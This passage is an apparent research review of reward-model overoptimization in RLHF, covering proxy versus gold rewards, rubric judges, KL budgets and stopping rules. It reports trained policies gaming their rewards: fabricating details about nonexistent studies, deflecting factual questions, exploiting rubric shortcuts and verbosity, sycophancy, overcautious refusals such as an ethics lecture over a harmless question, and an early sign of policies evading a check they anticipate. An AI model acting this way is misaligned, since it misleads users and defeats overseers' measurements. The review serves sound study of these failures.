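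The same pattern appears when an AI judge supplies the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each response against the criteria, and the reward was the weighted share it judged satisfied. Every 20 steps a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to questions outside the training set. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

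Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed difference in standards between the two judges can't explain the curves, because it would only shift one of them by a constant, not make one rise while the other falls. They concede that a stronger judge whose errors change along with the policy could produce the same pattern. To check, they looked at the criteria that only the cheap judge marked as satisfied, and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

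In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained two policies with different judges and kept everything else the same. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria, and the other, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. On HealthBench, an external benchmark of medical questions, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316. Stopping the first run at its peak would have prevented the decline, but that policy would still have scored lower than the one trained with the stronger judge.

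The results in *Rubric Dropout* point the other way. Its method ignores a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. For the 8-billion-parameter policy on science questions, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the peak only from 67.5% to 69.8%. On medical questions the peaks were practically equal. Here a less exploitable reward softened the decline but did little for the best score, as a practitioner who trusts early stopping would predict. This is compatible with the result from swapping the judge, because the swap also changed the judge's accuracy, whereas dropout kept the same judge and criteria.

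Policy size again made little difference. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge to a similar degree. Early in training, the whole panel rejected about 39% of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points for all three sizes. Yang and colleagues report no trend with size in the fall from the peak to the late average across three policies from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (16, 22 and 17 points on science questions, from smallest to largest).

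Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that larger policies peaked sooner. They trained policies to write stories with an online form of DPO, in which a judge compares fresh pairs of responses throughout training. For the gold reward, they used a 32-billion-parameter judge to compute Elo ratings from pairwise wins. When the training judge reasoned before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and smaller ones near the end of the run. But these peaks are measured in training steps, and a larger policy may move further in each step. The researchers don't claim to have found the mechanism.

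The results also show that a better reward can lose its advantage. With a trained 4-billion-parameter judge, a policy of the same size reached a peak rating of 803, well above what the untrained version of the judge achieved. By step 460 that policy's rating had dropped to 501, below the 542 of the policy with the untrained judge.

Raychev and colleagues do not fit a law to KL divergence because only smoothed measurements survive from their runs. Their one sweep over penalty weights, using judges that answer without reasoning, stayed below about 0.9 nats, and the weakest penalty gave the highest gold rating. One would expect this result before the gold rating peaks, where allowing more KL divergence still improves it.

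### When the gold reward levels off

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that gold reward levelled off, whereas other studies found that it declined. They trained Qwen and Llama policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters for 600 steps with an ordinary KL penalty, and used the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold reward. In the run they describe in detail, gold reward rose until around step 370 and then stayed flat. At the end, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward.

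Some mismatch between the proxy and the true reward is normal even when the flaw is harmless. If the proxy's errors were independent of quality, and both rewards were normally distributed on the same scale, about a fifth of the gain on a proxy that ranks 80% of pairs correctly, as theirs did, would not appear in the true reward. That share would stay constant. In the detailed run it grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, so independent noise alone doesn't explain the mismatch.

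The researchers attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, but the direct evidence is thin. A run with a penalty five times weaker lost 0.067 standard deviations after its peak, which is within the range of 0 to 0.10 for the standard runs. A longer run might also have declined eventually.

The policies' behavior changed substantially even though the average stayed flat. Policies trained against the Qwen-based proxy made up details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97–100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained against the Llama-based proxy learned to deflect, leaving 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21%. The two proxies had the same accuracy, 79.8%, but each policy learned the different behavior that its own proxy rewarded.

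The same experiment suggests that best-of-n curves can understate what training will do. The Qwen-based proxy over-rewarded heavy formatting, among other habits. By the end of training, heavy formatting accounted for 35% of the Qwen policy's unmatched reward. Under best-of-n it accounted for none, because selection alone cannot make a habit more common from one step to the next.

### What a synthetic gold reward leaves out

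In nearly all of these curves, the gold reward is itself a model. Gao and colleagues regard the unmeasured gap between labels and intent as their main limitation, and they also warn that the proxy and gold models may share errors. A policy that exploits a shared error will raise both scores.

Later work gives reasons to take the warning seriously. In one configuration of the story-writing experiment, 94% of the responses at the peak opened with the same line, and the gold judge still rated them highly. When Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare the best policies from two kinds of training, it preferred the gold judge's favorites in 42 of 80 cases, no better than chance. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with the stronger training judge, graders using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while graders without it preferred the original model. The rubric rewarded completeness,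 and its scores alone would have made the run look successful, although the responses had become less accurate and less concise.

The other gap is that none of the fitted curves includes a policy that is good at deliberate manipulation. Gao and colleagues did not expect their policies to be capable of it, and they advise caution in extrapolating their laws to more capable models, which might break the trends abruptly. Newer experiments with small policies have not filled this gap. Wang and colleagues looked for text addressed to the grader and found none. They did find a possible precursor in runs where they replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward, minus a fine, whenever one proxy scored a response above another by more than a fixed margin. Slightly more training responses than expected fell just short of that margin. They call this a first sign that policies learn to evade a check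 they can anticipate.

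## Will any reasonably accurate reward do, if training stops in time?

A reasonably accurate reward is sometimes enough. In the most favorable experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model reached about the same quality at the best point of each run with reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 50% to 69%. But top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the same policy when they were derived from a different model than the policy was. Even a well-matched reward allows only a limited gain, which grows very slowly as preference data increases.

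### How much gain the comparisons can support

The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues prove for the gain in gold reward depends on the data as well as on the KL budget K. In full, it is

$$\text{gold gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons, σ the spread of gold rewards, and p the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. In their model, each response has a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution, and the pairs to compare are fixed without knowledge of the prompt or the rewards. The part with K follows from the inequality behind the σ√(2K) bound.

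The part with M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels carry no information about any others, which therefore all look average. About 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt. A policy can do no better than pick the best of them, and the best of N normal draws lies on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. (The 1 in the formula allows for falling back on an average response.)

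To show that a policy can come close, they compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which uses up about M comparisons and yields a complete ranking. The policy then draws e^K of the relevant ones at random and picks the highest-ranked, at a cost of at most K nats. With p = 1, the numbers work out as follows:

| Comparisons | Ceiling on the gold gain | Budget beyond which the ceiling stops rising | Gain from the ranking method | Budget the method uses |
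|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.8σ | 7.1 nats | 2.1σ | 3.5 nats |
| 3,000 | 4.2σ | 8.7 nats | 2.4σ | 4.3 nats |
| 30,000 | 4.7σ | 11.0 nats | 2.8σ | 5.5 nats |
| 300,000 | 5.2σ | 13.3 nats | 3.2σ | 6.7 nats |

Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 24% and the budget worth using by 4.6 nats. If one response in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt, 300,000 comparisons support no more than 3,000 do in the table. The theory also leaves the right budget quite uncertain. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, it could lie between 6.7 and 13.3 nats.

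The theorem supports the practitioner less than it seems to. Its limit depends on the amount of data and not on flaws in the reward, because the proof uses a proxy reward equal to each response's expected gold reward given the comparisons. With that proxy, every policy's average gold reward equals its average proxy reward, so too large a budget wastes KL divergence but never lowers the gold reward. Evidence that a large budget risks overoptimization therefore has to come from experiments with trained reward models. A trained model doesn't score all unfamiliar responses as average. Some of its scores for them are too high, and a policy can move toward those responses.

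### The test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 real user prompts and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and labeled 300 pairs of responses per prompt. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They enlarged the dataset by adding whole prompts, so the smallest one covered two prompts. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they looked for the n at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward.

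For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. Across ten settings, including some with noisy labels or with sampled responses reweighted by the exponential formula, the line in √(ln M) explained 94.7% to 99.2%. The weakest fits came from the smallest proxy with noisy labels, where a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

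The square root is less certain than these percentages suggest. A straight line in ln M fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy (99.0%), and slightly better when its labels were noisy. The two are hard to tell apart because √(ln M) ranges only from 2.5 to 3.6 here. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root predicted significantly better. With either form, each tenfold increase in data brings a roughly constant or shrinking improvement.

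They tested the height of the peak but fitted no law to the KL divergence at which it occurred. Their largest n corresponds to 8 nats, which is below the budget the ceiling allows for most of their datasets if p is close to 1. The advice to let the budget grow with ln M is therefore mostly deduced from the theory.

Both optimization methods also only choose among responses the reference policy has written, so neither can gradually strengthen a behavior as reinforcement learning does. Aouad and colleagues name policy training as a next step. Their results, like the curves from Gao and colleagues, don't show what happens when two equally accurate rewards have different flaws.

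### Why a low test error isn't a guarantee

A reward model with low error on test data can still produce a poor policy, even with a KL penalty. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret, which is how far the trained policy falls short of the best one available. But how low is sufficient depends on the data distribution. For any fixed error level, there are realistic distributions on which a reward model can reach that level and still produce a policy with high regret. They show that similar problems persist with the kinds of regularization used in RLHF.

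A proxy can have a small average error on reference responses and still lead the optimal policy to favor an overrated response, as in the earlier example of the overrated phrase. Consider a response that the reference policy writes once in 10,000 times. If the KL penalty has weight β and the proxy scores all other responses alike, overrating this one by 9.2β is enough for the optimal policy to write it half the time, but adds only about 0.0009β to the average error on reference responses. For a one-in-a-million response, the required overrating is 13.8β, which adds about 0.000014β.

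A flaw that is a hundred times rarer needs to be only 1.5 times larger to do the same harm, and it contributes 67 times less to the average error. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because the inflated score outweighs it even when the divergence reaches 6.2 nats, as it does for the rarer flaw. A fixed cap on the divergence would do better. With a cap of 2 nats, the policy could write the one-in-a-million response no more than about 18% of the time.

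The practitioner has two good replies. First, the theorem proves that bad reward models exist, but it doesn't show that training on human comparisons tends to produce them. Second, as with the overrated phrase, a run that stops early may never reach the optimum.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the mathematics behind the second reply. Policy gradient methods, which include PPO, raise a response's score in proportion to its current probability and to how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. A response with probability 0.0001 therefore gets 1/3,000 of the increase that an equally rewarded response with probability 0.3 gets.

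They compare two runs from the same starting policy, one on the gold reward and one on a proxy that is wrong only about a rare set of responses. The two policies assign probabilities that differ by at most ε throughout a run of length T, provided the initial probability of the rare set is at most

$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here Δ is the largest error and B bounds the size of the feature vectors that describe responses. With Δ and B equal to 1 and ε at 0.05, a run of length 1 tolerates errors on responses with a combined probability of 4.5 in a million, and a run of length 2 tolerates only 2 in ten billion. These are worst-case figures, so the tolerance in practice is probably much larger. But the guaranteed tolerance shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer, so it justifies ignoring rare flaws in short runs but not in long ones.

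The proof covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a language model. It does allow responses to share features, so a rare flaw can also become more likely through its similarity to other responses. If the overrated phrase resembles a common one that earns a high reward, training will raise the probability of both, even though the rare phrase's own contribution to the gradient is tiny.

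### The best evidence for the practitioner

Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy on a benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a demanding one, *RewardBench 2*. For most of its 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. They then used PPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy against 17 reward models, with a KL penalty weight of 0.05, and recorded the best intermediate checkpoint from each reward model's runs. Using the best checkpoint comes close to stopping training in time, as the practitioner's claim requires.

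The policy started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Training it with reward models that got anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% of the benchmark right raised it to about the level of a comparable model trained with DPO, which scored 60.3. Only weaker reward models did noticeably worse. This is what we would expect if any reasonably accurate reward will do. Malik and colleagues note that an earlier comparison of PPO and DPO had found the same.

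The plateau disappeared when the reward model and the policy didn't match. The policy was Tulu, a model fine-tuned from the base version of Llama 3.1. Results dropped significantly when the reward model started instead from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which was built on the same base, and some of the highest-scoring reward models on the benchmark didn't help the policy at all. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from different prompts than PPO used. A weaker KL penalty, with a weight of 0.0325, didn't close the gap. These runs were judged at their best checkpoints, so early stopping can't explain or fix the difference.

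The practitioner can amend the claim to say that any reasonably accurate reward will do if it also matches the policy and the prompts. That would be sound advice, and Malik and colleagues give a version of it when they recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. But a practitioner who makes this amendment concedes that two rewards can look equally good on a benchmark and have very different peaks.

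### Whose responses the accuracy describes

The mismatch is easier to understand if we measure accuracy on the policy's own responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different mixtures of comparisons from the policy to be trained, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses. They used a separate high-quality reward model as the gold reward. They rescaled all rewards to a common range and measured each one's reward variance, which is how widely its scores vary over the policy's likely responses.

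| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned from UltraFeedback only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward, same ranking but compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Choosing between the two learned rewards by accuracy on the public dataset would favor the one trained on UltraFeedback. Rewards like this, accurate on the dataset but not on the policy's own text, worked poorly for training and tended to produce reward hacking, in which the policy raised its proxy reward without improving.

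Even perfect accuracy isn't enough. A version of the gold reward with compressed scores ranked every pair correctly, but training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of passes over the data, training on one learned reward even raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself.

Policy gradient training learns from differences between the scores of responses that the policy writes. If those scores are nearly equal, there is little to learn from, even if they rank the responses correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times longer.

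When training stops early, how fast a policy learns from a reward can matter more than the reward's accuracy, and a 66% accurate reward can give better results than a perfectly accurate one. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer, the gold reward under the learned rewards leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. The more accurate rewards also typically reached a given gold reward at a smaller KL divergence. Many of the problems caused by an inaccurate reward therefore don't show up in a short run, which helps practitioners as long as they can keep the run short.

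Some reward errors even help. Shang and colleagues prove that policy gradient training can get stuck for an arbitrarily long time on a mediocre response that the policy already writes often, even when a better but rarer one exists. Training on a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre response a low score moves the policy away from it, so the gold reward rises faster than it would if the policy were trained on the gold reward itself. For the same reason, partial credit for partly correct answers can slow learning if the starting policy produces them far more often than fully correct ones. Whether an error is harmful therefore depends on the starting policy as well as the reward.

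### Does less accuracy ever produce a better model?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues make the strongest claim in this direction in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024). They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to answer ambiguous factual questions. Their reward models scored relevance, factuality or completeness, and they varied the number of training steps to get accuracies from about 44% to 77%. PPO stopped whenever the KL divergence crossed a threshold. For all three qualities, the best language models came from reward models of moderate accuracy.

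The experiment closely follows what practitioners do, so its result would be encouraging if it held up, but the evaluation is weak. Chen and colleagues scored the finished models with three other reward models, which they describe as highly accurate, but whose accuracies were only 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%. The most accurate training rewards reached 69%, 77% and 70% on the same three qualities. When the evaluation models are hardly more accurate than the training rewards, a moderately accurate reward could score best because its errors happen to resemble theirs. Chen and colleagues also picked the best performers from many combinations of accuracy and training length, which favors lucky results.

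Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models cause overfitting. Reward variance is another possible explanation, at least for relevance, where the best-performing reward model gave higher and more variable scores than the most accurate one.

### How well accuracy predicts the result

Most studies find that a reward model's accuracy partly predicts how well optimizing it will work, but less so for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. For *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on copies of one dataset, each with a different share of its labels flipped at random. Each model took a turn as the gold reward while the other nine acted as proxies. They then measured what share of the gold reward's possible gain a policy captured by optimizing a proxy instead. Accuracy correlated with that share at 0.75 under best-of-n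 and 0.64 under PPO without a KL penalty, so it accounted for about 57% and 41% of the variation. Policies trained on similarly accurate rewards sometimes captured very different shares.

Randomly flipped labels should be a favorable case for accuracy, because they don't systematically reward any particular habit. The ten models also shared a base model and prompts, which may be why testing them on the policy's own responses didn't consistently improve the predictions, as it did for Razin and colleagues. Under PPO, the best predictions came from pairs that set a very good response against a middling one. PPO moves the policy toward responses that score highly, so it depends on how well the reward ranks those responses, and an average over ordinary pairs contains little information about that.

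Malik and colleagues found an even stronger link for best-of-n, a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. They selected from 16 responses, which is only 1.8 nats of KL divergence. Best-of-n chooses among the reference policy's own responses, so it mostly needs a reward that ranks ordinary text well. Researchers call the discrepancy between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy the "proxy gap", and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) counts it among the field's recurring problems.

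In some robotics tasks, a reward model's accuracy does predict the result of reinforcement learning. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation in simulated tasks between a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the performance of the robots trained with it. The reward models predicted progress or success from videos of full episodes, and the simulator could report the correct answer exactly. When the goal is this well defined, a reward that is accurate on average is probably less likely to have errors that training can exploit, although the study doesn't test this explanation.

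The weak evidence from Gao and colleagues that rewards with equal validation loss are equally robust also comes from favorable conditions. Their proxies shared an architecture and a source of training and test responses, and were tested only with best-of-1,000 selection. Two such models with the same loss are unlikely to have very different flaws. Validation loss is also a finer measure than accuracy, since it reflects the reward model's confidence as well as its ranking.

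Studies that look beyond average accuracy suggest that a reward's particular flaws matter too. In *R-Align* (2026), the AI judges compared had nearly the same accuracy, between 73% and 76% on one benchmark, and their accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the policies trained on them. A weak correlation is expected over such a narrow range. But a score based on the judges' rationales predicted policy quality much better, so judges with similar accuracy still differed in a way that mattered for training. The paper attributes this to misleading cues that happen to accompany the right verdict. A policy can learn to produce those cues without the quality that usually comes with them.

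*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a review, cites a finding that pessimistic evaluations, which look for a reward model's shortcomings, predict the trained model's quality better than the reward model's average performance does. Shang and colleagues got a similar improvement by weighting ranking errors by how much harm they should do in policy gradient training. Their measures usually predicted results better than plain accuracy did across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. Even with this weighting, a developer can't reliably tell from a test set which reward will train the better model.

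## Can the stopping point be found without the gold reward?

Developers can find the stopping point only with a signal whose errors differ from those of the training reward. If a second reward model, a benchmark or a panel of raters shares the training reward's bias, its scores will keep rising after quality has begun to fall. One stopping rule is proven to keep the gold reward from ever declining, but its user must know in advance how far the proxy reward can differ from the gold reward. In the rule's own tests, using it meant giving up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

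### A preset KL threshold

The simplest rule is to stop when the KL divergence reaches a preset value. An approximate value would be enough, since the fitted curve for reinforcement learning is fairly flat around its peak.

However, peaks differ by much more than a factor of two between setups. In *APLOT*, several reward models stopped helping beyond 2 nats. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), the gold reward of a 410-million-parameter policy collapsed only beyond about 200 nats. Part of the difference comes from the method, since *APLOT* used best-of-n and Wolf and colleagues used PPO.

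A stopping threshold should carry over better between runs that use the same method and reward model. A developer could do a trial run with a large reward model in place of the gold reward, then stop the real run at the point where the large model's score peaked. The trial would miss any flaw that the large model shares with the proxy, in which case the gold reward could peak earlier.

### A second reward model

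In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tried a check that needs no gold reward. As Lambert describes it, they split their preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one model and scored it with both. If the held-out model's score falls behind the other's, the policy is exploiting something peculiar to the model it trains against.

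This works for accidental flaws. If one half of the data happens to contain a rare phrase in three good responses, the model trained on that half may overrate the phrase, and the other model probably won't. It doesn't work for flaws that both models learn from their data.

Suppose people like longer answers, but only up to a point. Let ℓ be a response's length in standard deviations above the reference policy's average, and let its value to people be ℓ − ℓ²/2. The ideal answer is one standard deviation longer than average, and an answer two standard deviations longer is no better than an average one. A reward model that is linear in ℓ will add one point per standard deviation, because that is the best linear fit on reference responses. Two such models trained on separate halves of the data will both learn this slope.

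Let both models also judge the rest of a response's quality correctly, and give each its own independent noise. If length, remaining quality and noise are all independent and normal with variance 1, the optimal policies score as follows, relative to the reference policy:

| β | KL (nats) | Training judge | Held-out judge | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | **2.0** (peak) |
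| 0.33 | 13.5 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

At 24 nats the whole gain in gold reward is gone, yet the held-out judge's score is twice what it was at the peak. The gap between the judges doesn't reveal the stopping point either, because the held-out score is two-thirds of the training score in every row. The other third comes from the training judge's private noise, which wastes some KL divergence but never lowers the gold reward. So in this example the held-out judge detects that noise but not the error that lowers the gold reward.

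Real judges share a bias toward longer answers. Lambert notes that AlpacaEval and WildBench, two chat benchmarks graded by language models, had to correct for it. A judge with a different base model and different training labels from the proxy should share fewer of its flaws. Wang and colleagues found, for instance, that policies trained against a Qwen-based proxy and a Llama-based proxy developed different bad habits.

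### Human ratings

People can also rate the policy's responses during training, as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries in 2020. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends evaluating the finished system with held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

Finding a peak this way takes many ratings. A developer needs about 4,900 comparisons to distinguish a checkpoint that people prefer to its predecessor 52% of the time from one that is no better (at a 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference). Testing ten checkpoints would take about 49,000 comparisons, close to the 60,000 labels on which Ziegler and colleagues trained their summarization models. A developer who only wanted to catch a large decline would need fewer.

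Fresh ratings also fail when the raters have the same blind spots as the labelers who trained the reward. The labelers in Ziegler and colleagues' study, for example, would have rated the copied summaries highly again. Users can have blind spots too. Lambert recounts that users in A/B tests preferred the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

### Benchmarks

Benchmarks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, are less likely to share a preference model's biases. But they measure only part of what a developer wants, and different benchmarks can favor different checkpoints. Lambert gives the example of Olmo 3, an open language model. Its developers released the checkpoint with the better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores rather than the ones that did best on chat benchmarks graded by a language model. He also quotes a 2023 report on Qwen,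 in which DPO improved human preference ratings but worsened benchmark results. In both cases, the best stopping point depended on what the developers wanted from the model.

Once a developer trusts a score, deciding when to stop is comparatively easy. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ending a run after two consecutive drops in the run's evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint. They tested the rule on a simulated computing cluster. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the rest, it kept rising.

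| Stopping rule | Share of declining runs stopped | Share of healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive drops in evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Fixed point, halfway through the run | 100% | 64.5% |

Waiting for four drops almost never stopped a run, while stopping after one risked ending healthy runs because of noise. The rule saved 24% of the planned computation with an evaluation after every 5% of the run, but less than 1% with an evaluation after every 30%.

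These results test the stopping rule but provide little evidence about the signal it uses. Zhang and colleagues generated the curves and assumed that the evaluation score follows true quality, so a shared bias could not arise. Their RLHF runs also never level off, whereas those of Wang and colleagues did. If the scores of a flat run differ only by independent noise, six evaluations will contain two drops in a row about half the time. Stopping a flat run does no harm, but the same noise could end a run that was still improving slowly.

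### Outliers inside the reward model

A developer can also look at how the reward model represents a response internally, not only at its score. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers, under pressure to keep only what helps predict the labelers' choices. Responses from the reference policy form a cloud in this space. For each response from the trained policy, they measure the distance to the cloud's center, scaled by the cloud's spread in each direction. If the cloud is roughly normal, they can calculate the probability that a reference response would be that far away, and they flag the trained policy's response if this probability is below 1%. The share of flagged responses is their warning signal.

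Miao and colleagues tested this outlier signal on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With ordinary reward models, the share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. The flagged responses matched those GPT-4 had marked as reward hacking because they were overcautious, off target, or wordy and repetitive. In one case, the policy refused a request for information about pet chinchillas and lectured the user on ethics. Miao and colleagues suggest using the signal to tune training settings and to stop early.

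The signal measures distance, so unlike a second judge it could flag the overlong answers in the example above even if every judge liked them. It could also flag unusually good answers, although in these experiments the normal responses stayed inside the cloud. A more serious problem is that it may miss flaws labelers can't see. If they don't notice that a citation is invented, the flaw can't affect their choices, so the compression will tend to discard the information that would reveal it. GPT-4 also looked only for known kinds of reward hacking, so the signal is untested on new ones. The method requires this special reward model, because in an ordinary one the outliers were scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked responses.

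### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from geometry. They study small decision problems with a finite number of states and actions. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Using these frequencies as coordinates makes each policy a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a many-dimensional convex shape with flat sides. A policy's total reward is a linear function of its coordinates, so each reward function corresponds to a direction, and training moves the policy through the shape in the direction of the proxy reward.

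If the proxy and gold directions are less than 90° apart, training raises both rewards at first. When the policy reaches a wall, it can only move along it, in the direction that raises the proxy reward most. Each new wall turns the path further from the proxy direction. If the path turns more than 90° from the gold direction, the gold reward starts to fall.

The stopping rule needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the two rewards. Let φ be the angle between the path and the proxy reward's direction. In the worst case the gold direction lies on the far side of the proxy's, at an angle of φ + θ to the path, and the gold reward keeps rising as long as this angle is below 90°. That condition is the same as cos φ > sin θ. The developer can measure cos φ without the gold reward, because it is the proxy gain per unit of distance divided by the length ‖R‖ of the proxy reward vector. She should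 therefore stop when

$$\frac{\text{proxy gain of the next step}}{\text{length of the next step}}\;<\;\sin\theta\,\lVert R\rVert$$

With θ at 30°, the rule stops training when the proxy reward grows at less than half its maximum rate. Suppose the first wall turns the path 50° away from the proxy direction. The proxy reward now grows at 64% of its maximum rate, so training continues, and the gold reward is sure to rise because its direction is at most 80° from the path. A second wall turns the path 70° away from the proxy direction, the rate drops to 34%, and the rule stops training because the gold direction could now be 100° from the path. But the gold direction could also be only 40° from the path, in which case training stops while the gold reward is still rising at 77% of its maximum rate, and the further gain is lost.

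Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grids, trees and random environments with up to 512 states, using proxy rewards at various angles to the gold reward. Without the rule, the gold reward declined after a peak in 19.3% of the 30,400 experiments. With it, the gold reward never declined, but stopping early lost the amount of reward mentioned at the start. They note that the rule can end with less gold reward than training to the end, and recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

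The main obstacle in practice is estimating the angle. One proposal is to estimate it from the amount of training data, or directly from an expensive source of true reward such as expert judgment. If the estimate is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the true reward falls as much as it would with no stopping rule. A larger estimate is safer but stops training sooner, because the threshold rises from 17% of the maximum rate at 10° to 87% at 60°.

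A second obstacle with language models is that the states are all possible texts, so the distances in the formula can only be approximated from samples. The square root of KL divergence would be a poor substitute for these distances. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to this square root, so the proxy's rate of gain hardly slows even while the gold reward falls. The judges in the length example behave the same way.

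### Retraining the reward on fresh data

A developer can also try to move the peak instead of looking for it. She trains for a short distance, collects comparisons of the new policy's responses, retrains the reward model on them and continues. In the length example, the policy's answers in the first row of the table are one standard deviation longer than the original average. A straight-line reward model fitted to people's judgments of those answers would give no bonus for length, which would remove the cause of the later decline.

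Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, where distance is the square root of KL divergence, each round gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), with β again the fitted coefficient. Adding up the rounds gives

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)$$

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k to the gold reward, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up from one round to the next. The α term doesn't change, so retraining doesn't reduce the loss from independent noise.

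With α at 1 and β at 0.5, a single round that stops at its peak, 7.4 nats, gains 1.36 in gold reward. Four rounds covering the same total distance, measured as the square root of KL, would gain 3.24. Each would cover only about 0.46 nats, so every round would stop well before its own peak and the exact stopping point would matter much less. But the formula is unreliable at such short distances, and Gao and colleagues warn that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds. For seven rounds, the formula gives a gain of 4.00, more than the 3.84 that any policy within 7.4 nats could gain if gold rewards are normal with variance 1.

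Wolf and colleagues retrained proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters over four rounds, using labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, and the policies no longer collapsed at high KL divergence. Both improvements held even when each new reward model was trained only on the latest batch of comparisons, so fresh responses helped without a larger dataset. Pooling all the batches worked better still. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

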